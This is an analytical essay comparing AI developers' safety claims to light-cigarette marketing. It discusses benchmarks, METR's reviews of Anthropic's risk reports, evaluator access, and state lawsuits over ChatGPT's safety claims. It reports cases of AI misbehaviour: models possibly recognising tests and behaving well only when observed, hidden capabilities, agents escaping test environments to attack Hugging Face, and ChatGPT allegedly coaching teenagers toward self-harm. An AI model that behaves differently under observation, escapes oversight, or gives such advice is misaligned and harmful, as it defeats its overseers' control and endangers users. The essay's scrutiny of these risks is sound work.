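A low correlation with capabilities doesn't make a benchmark good, either, because the benchmark may measure something else that has little to do with harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) test only for predefined risks, such as toxic language or a fixed list of jailbreaks. Only two test for dangers that nobody had anticipated. In 166 benchmarks, the main result was a pass rate, which counts a rude remark and a recipe for poison as one failure each. Just 36 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale.

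Pass rates also don't reflect how people use a model. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. If a model refuses 95% of harmful requests in each of two categories, but users make one kind a hundred times as often, it will answer a hundred times as many of that kind, even though its scores are identical. Smoking machines had a related flaw, because they took fixed puffs regardless of how people smoked.

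Yu and colleagues classified how researchers built their benchmarks but did not test whether models with better scores cause less harm. Their findings leave the link between score and harm unproven, whereas the biomarker studies of smokers contradicted the tar ratings. AI researchers have no equivalent of a urine test. The nearest thing is reports of misuse, such as the report that hackers thought to be backed by China used Anthropic's model Claude for spying (CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*). But these reports cover only the misuse that a company detects and chooses to disclose.

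### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

Because no benchmark settles how dangerous a model is, some developers now publish longer arguments that draw on tests, monitoring and past experience. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight claims about misalignment, in which models pursue aims their developers did not intend, including the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal. Among the limitations, Anthropic lists the chance that models recognise tests more often than it believes. A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test would be like a ventilated cigarette, whose holes stay open on the testing machine but can be covered by a smoker's fingers or lips.

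*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

An outside evaluator is a body other than the developer that tests a model or reviews the developer's safety claims. Of these, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has examined Anthropic's claims most closely in public. In October 2026, three of its staff published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had said, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would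 detect a higher risk if there were one. From examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they concluded that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

So a company's conclusion can be right even when its evidence falls short. That matters because limited capability protects people only until the models improve. The review was also limited, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and based their agreement on their assessment of its argument, not on their own tests.

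METR raised similar objections about a different risk, that AI systems could take over AI research and speed it up dangerously. Anthropic's February 2026 report called this risk very low, but METR replied in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the company had not adequately supported this conclusion. In its review of the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again accepted that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models available in mid-July had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

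The August report also allows a comparison of private and public statements, which was central to the cigarette case. In public, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just under two and added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

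Anthropic's public statement left out the uncertainty and was more reassuring than the private version, so readers were right to want the fuller version. But the cigarette companies did much worse when they dismissed compensation as poorly documented after their own research had supported it. Anthropic's public statement matched its central estimate, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. The company also gave the private version to a reviewer who could write about the difference.

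### Access, vetoes and redactions

The value of an outside review depends on what the reviewers may see and publish, and METR's terms changed during 2026. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave METR scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and ten business days of access to the model. METR drafted a summary, which Anthropic could then edit before METR signed off on it. METR (2026) published its evaluation of the model on September 1. For the October review of misalignment, Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the text. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes after the company's comments.

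On October 15, Anthropic announced a broader arrangement. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes "employee-like access" for a METR team, which will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic says it cannot release everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious users or competitors, so it wants evaluators to see the evidence and report what they conclude. Six METR employees received company equipment and desks. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their findings. The company can still require them to redact certain sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

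In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. METR could freely share its main conclusions, and it could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

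This is an improvement on the cigarette companies' secrecy, which took lawsuits to end, because readers know that something is missing and roughly how much it mattered. They still have to trust METR's reading of it, and METR acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Some critics doubt that METR deserves that trust. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (September 2026), Gyges argued that METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it reviews, and that Anthropic could take back any power METR has over it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with financial auditing, where such ties could disqualify an accountant.

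The point about power is hard to answer, because Anthropic granted the access voluntarily. The point about closeness is weaker than it looks, because METR has repeatedly published criticism that Anthropic can't have welcomed, even when the company could have blocked it. A captured reviewer would be unlikely to do that, though it doesn't prove METR is independent.

Most of this evidence concerns one company, Anthropic, which is perhaps unusually open. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Google, Meta and OpenAI as well as Anthropic. It would be a mistake to judge the whole industry, favourably or unfavourably, by the developer that has shown reviewers the most.

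### Whether safeguards lead to riskier releases

Smokers compensated for weaker smoke by drawing harder. AI developers might do something loosely similar if a safeguard that works gives them a reason to release a more dangerous model. Suppose a model could cause 10 units of harm and a filter stops 90% of it, leaving 1. If having the filter leads the company to release a successor that could cause 100 units, 10 get through. The filter works as the company claims, but the public is no safer than it would have been with the first model unfiltered. The numbers are invented and the idea is a conjecture, but there is evidence for parts of it.

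AI companies now rely on safeguards to justify releasing their models. Stein-Perlman (2025) reports in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* that until about May 2025, developers argued that their models lacked dangerous capabilities. By August, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had acknowledged that their strongest models might help extremists make biological weapons. They released the models anyway, saying filters would block harmful answers and security would stop such groups from stealing the models. Stein-Perlman found Anthropic's and OpenAI's evidence for their filters fairly good, though incomplete. He thought xAI's claims were dubious, noting that its model did not refuse direct requests about making sarin, a nerve gas.

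The written policies also let some companies relax their safeguards. Stein-Perlman quotes a clause in which Anthropic says it might lower its requirements if a rival reached the same capability level without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. The company promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the government to act. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had comparable clauses, and OpenAI's required it to stay more protective than the rival. Each company's reasoning may be sound on its own, but if several companies follow it, total risk can rise while each believes it has added little.

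A more recent dispute is over the third version of Anthropic's safety policy, which dropped promises that the company would slow down or pause on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Nathan Calvin, an advocate for AI safety laws, included this change in a list of criticisms. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the list and the reply from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei defended the change as necessary flexibility and restated the company's "race to the top" strategy, in which a developer raises standards across the industry by showing that it can build powerful AI responsibly. He argued that this works far better if the company is at the frontier, which makes safety a reason to build more capable models.

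Amodei's reply also contains evidence against the conjecture. He listed sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, including strict biological filters and a delay to its Mythos model. A company that used every gain in safety to pursue more capability would not have made these sacrifices.

It is not known whether the companies would have released the same models without filters. If so, the filters reduced risk, but if the companies would have held the models back, the filters may have increased it. The rise in Anthropic's misalignment rating is consistent with both possibilities, as is the finding by Jurkovic and colleagues that limited capability provided most of the protection. Internal records of release decisions could help settle this, as company papers did for cigarettes. Either way, the mechanism differs from that of light cigarettes, since nothing suggests that developers aim for a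 constant level of risk as smokers do for nicotine.

### The dispute over the tobacco comparison

Writers who compare AI with tobacco disagree about what the two industries have in common. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy (2025), which the state's governor commissioned, draws lessons from tobacco about the need for disclosure and independent verification, but does not equate the motives of AI developers with those of cigarette companies. That restraint seems right, because independent checks are useful whether a company is lying or wrongly believes its own claims.

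Guest (2026) goes much further in *We've been here before!*. She argues that much suggests AI companies are "*knowingly* misleading us", as earlier industries did, and points to their funding of researchers and institutes. Such funding is a good reason to check for bias, but it is weak evidence of what executives know. In the cigarette case, it took internal reports and memoranda to establish that.

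In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI executives do almost the opposite of what tobacco executives did. Tobacco executives cast doubt on proven harm, while AI executives publicise the possibility that their products could one day end civilisation. He thinks this draws politicians away from present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes, and suggests that only the companies can handle the danger. As evidence, he notes that executives who called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023 did not observe it themselves. That is inconsistent, but it does not prove they were feigning fear, since a company may want everyone to stop and still refuse to stop alone.

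Kayser-Bril has identified a real difference. Anthropic's August report includes facts that a cigarette company of the 1970s would probably have kept secret. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists topics from it, including a case of unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources and a production run that trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour. But openness about danger does not rule out safetywashing. People bought light cigarettes because they were afraid of smoking, and a developer that warns about AI in general may still overstate how safe its own model is.

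In an interview with Anderson Cooper on CBS's *60 Minutes*, broadcast in November 2025 and covered by Fortune (2025), Amodei himself cited cigarette makers as a warning, because they knew about dangers and did not talk about them. When asked about the criticism that Anthropic's approach was "safety theater", he said that people could verify some of the company's claims now, while others would depend on the future, according to CBS News.

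All of these comparisons are with the tobacco industry in general and concern whether companies hide danger or exaggerate it. The narrower comparison with light cigarettes and their flattering test scores seems to have been developed little, if at all, in print. Kayser-Bril does not mention it, although it would fit an industry that talks openly about risk better than the comparison with tobacco companies' denials does.

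## AI products advertised as safe and the lawsuits over them

Chatbot users see advertisements and help pages, much as smokers saw the word "light" on a pack. Few read risk reports or benchmark results. Since June 2026, US states have been suing OpenAI over its public claims about the safety of ChatGPT. No court appears to have decided yet whether any of those claims was false.

### Florida's complaint

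Florida sued first, on June 1, 2026, in a state court in Highlands County. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names five OpenAI entities and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and makes ten legal claims, from deceptive trade practices to negligence and public nuisance. It attacks many statements about how reliable ChatGPT is, and three about safety:

- "Built with safety in mind", from OpenAI's page on parental controls. The complaint opens with a screenshot of this line and answers it with "Not so", as Orlando Weekly reported.
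- Safety is "core to our mission", from OpenAI's website.
- "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default", from a LinkedIn post.

The alleged harms include several deaths. Adam Raine, 16, killed himself after long conversations in which, according to his family's lawsuit, ChatGPT helped him plan his death. Sam Nelson, a Texas teenager, died after ChatGPT allegedly told him he could safely combine kratom, a supplement, with the anti-anxiety drug Xanax. A student at Florida State University allegedly asked ChatGPT how to operate a handgun minutes before he killed two people and injured six.

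Florida also alleges that ChatGPT causes addiction, loneliness and cognitive decline, but its evidence for these harms is weaker. It cites a four-week study in which people who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier, but lonely people may choose to spend more time with a chatbot. Another study found that people using AI misdiagnosed medical conditions as often as people working without it. The lack of improvement counts against advertising ChatGPT as a health adviser, but the study didn't find that AI made diagnoses worse.

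Most of the internal warnings concern GPT-4o, a model that five of the users in the complaint used. Florida alleges that OpenAI moved the launch up to beat Google by a day and cut safety testing from months to a week, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time. It also alleges that OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on how to control advanced AI and gave it 1% to 2%. Jan Leike, who led that team, wrote when he left in 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

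If these allegations are true, OpenAI rushed an important product and broke a promise to its own researchers. But the state claims personal knowledge only of OpenAI's public statements and took much of the rest from an April 2026 *New Yorker* article, whereas Judge Kessler could draw on the cigarette companies' internal files. The warnings also can't show what OpenAI knew about how well its parental controls worked, because they date from 2022 to 2024 and OpenAI introduced the controls in September 2025.

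Florida wants the court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks or failing to warn of them, and from collecting data on children under 13 without a parent's verified consent. It also seeks damages and civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation.

Florida's case against OpenAI spent the summer in federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon (Breckenridge (2026), *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*). In September a federal judge returned it to state court (Dickerson (2026), *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On September 28, Florida asked for a temporary injunction that would keep minors in the state off ChatGPT, stop OpenAI from misrepresenting its safety, and bar the company from developing new models without independent safeguards (Stan (2026), *Stop calling it safe*). The court does not appear to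 have ruled by early December 2026.

### The suits by other states

On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts under consumer protection law. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Arizona also alleges that it encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from sharing it with their parents or friends. The core allegation in all eight suits is that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing, according to Zweifel-Keegan in *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*.

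Bernard and Hendrix (2026) found in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states behind the eight lawsuits share lawyers and that their complaints contain large identical passages, so the number of suits adds little to the evidence. Texas filed a separate suit against OpenAI and Altman on October 23, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children (Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*).

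None of these later suits seems to have produced a ruling yet, and they may end without findings of fact. In August 2026, Meta settled with nearly every state, ending a trial over teenagers' use of social media. If OpenAI also settled, the public might never learn whether its claims were false or what its staff knew.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack. It lists parental controls, reminders to take a break, and limits on what the model will discuss with younger users. In August 2026 it added ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features with stricter safeguards and parental controls. The company concedes that "no system can be perfect" and wants industry-wide rules, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

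OpenAI also told Levy that ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over, that anyone under 18 needs a parent's permission, and that the teenage version is meant to reduce exposure to self-harm, violence, eating disorders and sexual content. OpenAI says that nearly nine in ten teenage users turn to ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that they spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on it.

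Those figures are evidence against the suggestion that most teenagers are hooked, but they provide little evidence about the teenagers in the complaints. If 95% of users spent five minutes a day and 5% spent three hours, the average would still be under 14 minutes. A teenager who uses ChatGPT for homework may also use it for other things.

Florida filed its complaint before ChatGPT for Teens came out, so the state's allegations concern earlier protections. It alleges that the free version did not check ages, and that parents received alerts only if they had linked their account to their child's, and then only in "limited situations". Some of this may have changed since. Adam Raine died before OpenAI introduced any parental controls, so his death is evidence about the product without them.

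OpenAI has so far defended itself in court mainly on other grounds. It has asked a federal court to dismiss three private suits over the Florida State University shooting, arguing that a chatbot isn't liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime and that ChatGPT is not a "product" (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The second argument could defeat Florida's two product liability claims, but it would not help against the deceptive advertising claim, because Florida's consumer statute covers services as well as goods.

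### What the states have to prove

Florida brings two claims that resemble the cigarette case, one for deceptive practices under the state's consumer protection act and one for fraud.

| | Cigarette companies, 2006 (RICO) | Florida: deceptive practices | Florida: fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | False or misleading on a point important to buyers | A statement, omission or practice likely to mislead a reasonable consumer | A false statement that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers |
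| Knowledge | Knew, or recklessly disregarded the truth | Not part of the definition; penalties require that the company "knew or should have known" | Florida alleges OpenAI knew or should have known |
| Intent | To deceive | Not part of the definition | Florida alleges OpenAI meant to attract users |
| Effect on buyers | None required | Likely to mislead, to the consumer's detriment | Consumers relied on the statement and suffered harm |
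| Wider pattern | An enterprise and at least two criminal acts | None | None |

Florida has to prove much less under its consumer act than the government did under RICO. A company can violate the act with misleading advertising even if it sincerely believes its chatbot is safe. So even if Florida wins on deceptive practices, it will not have shown that OpenAI knowingly deceived people, as the cigarette companies did. The fraud claim is closer to the cigarette case. In one respect it is harder to prove than the government's 2006 case, because Florida alleges that consumers relied on the safety claims and will presumably have to prove it.

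Knowledge may be the most awkward element for Florida. One of the state's main exhibits is OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, in which the company acknowledged that the model might give advice on committing crimes. The report establishes that OpenAI knew of the danger, but OpenAI published it, while Philip Morris kept Goodman's findings on Marlboro Lights to itself. Florida's better argument is that parents don't read technical reports, so a warning there does nothing to correct an advertisement. The consumer act covers omissions, and a court could accept that argument without finding that OpenAI hid anything.

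### A mission and a named safeguard

"Core to our mission" will be difficult to prove false because it describes what a company cares about, and a company can care about safety, spend heavily on it and still sell something dangerous. Courts also tend to treat such vague praise as puffery, which no reasonable buyer takes as a factual promise. Florida would need evidence of how OpenAI set its priorities. The computing pledge comes closest because its 20% figure can be checked, but it concerned a research team, and few people choosing a chatbot would have heard of it.

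California's lawsuit, filed on November 16, 2026, challenges more specific statements. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it monitored its experimental models closely and tested them in secure environments the models could not leave. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents running on those models reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI software, for about two and a half days. California says OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later and has since admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

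An attack that went unnoticed for days is hard to reconcile with constant oversight, though one escape would not prove that OpenAI had no monitoring. It should be possible to tell from logs and alerts who was watching and what they saw. Goodman's measurements provided the same kind of evidence against "lowered tar & nicotine", a claim specific enough for them to contradict. California also accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages, so the state may have to press for the records that would show whether oversight was constant.

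The claim about teenagers falls between these two. "Helps" is cautious, since even a modest reduction in harm would make it true. "By default" is riskier for OpenAI because it implies that the protection works without anyone switching it on. Protections for 14-year-olds won't apply if the company can't tell that a user is 14. Florida alleges that children could give a false date of birth or use ChatGPT without an account.

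### Whether the teenage protections reduce harm

Florida cites two tests of how chatbots respond to teenagers. In one, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as teenagers and talked to ChatGPT. It usually gave a brief warning, then a detailed, personalised plan for taking drugs, eating very little or self-injuring. In the other, the psychiatrist Andrew Clark put proposals from fictional distressed adolescents to several chatbots, including ChatGPT. In 90% of cases, the chatbots supported a depressed girl's plan to stay in her room for a month without human contact. They supported dropping out of school in 40% of cases and dating an older teacher in 30%.

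Both tests are good evidence that the safeguards of the time often failed. They date from August 2025, a month before the parental controls, and Clark's percentages combine several companies' products. Neither test compares teenagers who have the protections with teenagers who don't, as a test of OpenAI's claim would need to.

A safeguard can fail often and still be worth having. Suppose, using invented numbers, that teenagers have 1,000 conversations about self-harm, and ChatGPT gives dangerous advice in 100 of them without protections and in 40 with protections. Those 40 failures are terrible, but the protections prevented 60 others. If reassured parents then supervise less and the number of conversations rises to 2,500, the same failure rate produces 100 failures, which cancels the benefit. Only this second case resembles compensation by smokers of light cigarettes, and it is not clear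 which case is closer to the truth.

A randomised trial could test whether the controls protect teenagers. Researchers would help a random half of a large group of families set up the controls, then have graders who did not know which family was which count dangerous exchanges in both halves. The count would have to include other chatbots and use without an account, since a teenager who is blocked may go elsewhere. Deaths and serious injuries are too rare to measure in a trial of ordinary size. If one teenager in 10,000 suffered such an injury each year and the controls halved that risk, a one-year trial would need about 470,000 teenagers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. OpenAI could come close to such a trial by introducing new protections region by region, in random order, and giving outside researchers the results.

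### Whether assurances make people less careful

Florida says that consumers relied on OpenAI's safety claims when deciding whether to use ChatGPT, but its complaint cites no survey or experiment showing this. In the cigarette case, the government had expert estimates of why smokers chose lights. People may use ChatGPT because it is free, useful and familiar, without ever thinking about whether it is safe. Parents seem likelier to be influenced, since the claim that it "helps keep teens safe by default" is directly relevant to whether they let their teenagers use it.

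An experiment could measure that influence by randomly assigning parents to see OpenAI's slogan, a plain account of each protection and its gaps, or neither. Researchers would then record how many parents linked their account to their child's, what limits they set, and how long the child spent on ChatGPT over the next few months. If parents who saw the slogan supervised less than those who saw the plain account, the slogan would be giving them more confidence than the facts do.

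Researchers could run a similar test with adults who ask a chatbot for medical advice. The chatbot would give some answers that the researchers knew to be wrong, and half the participants would first read an assurance that it was safe. If those participants followed more of the wrong answers than the others did, the assurance would have done harm even if it was entirely true. If the assurance made no difference, that result would weaken Florida's fraud claim most, because that claim depends on people having believed what OpenAI told them.
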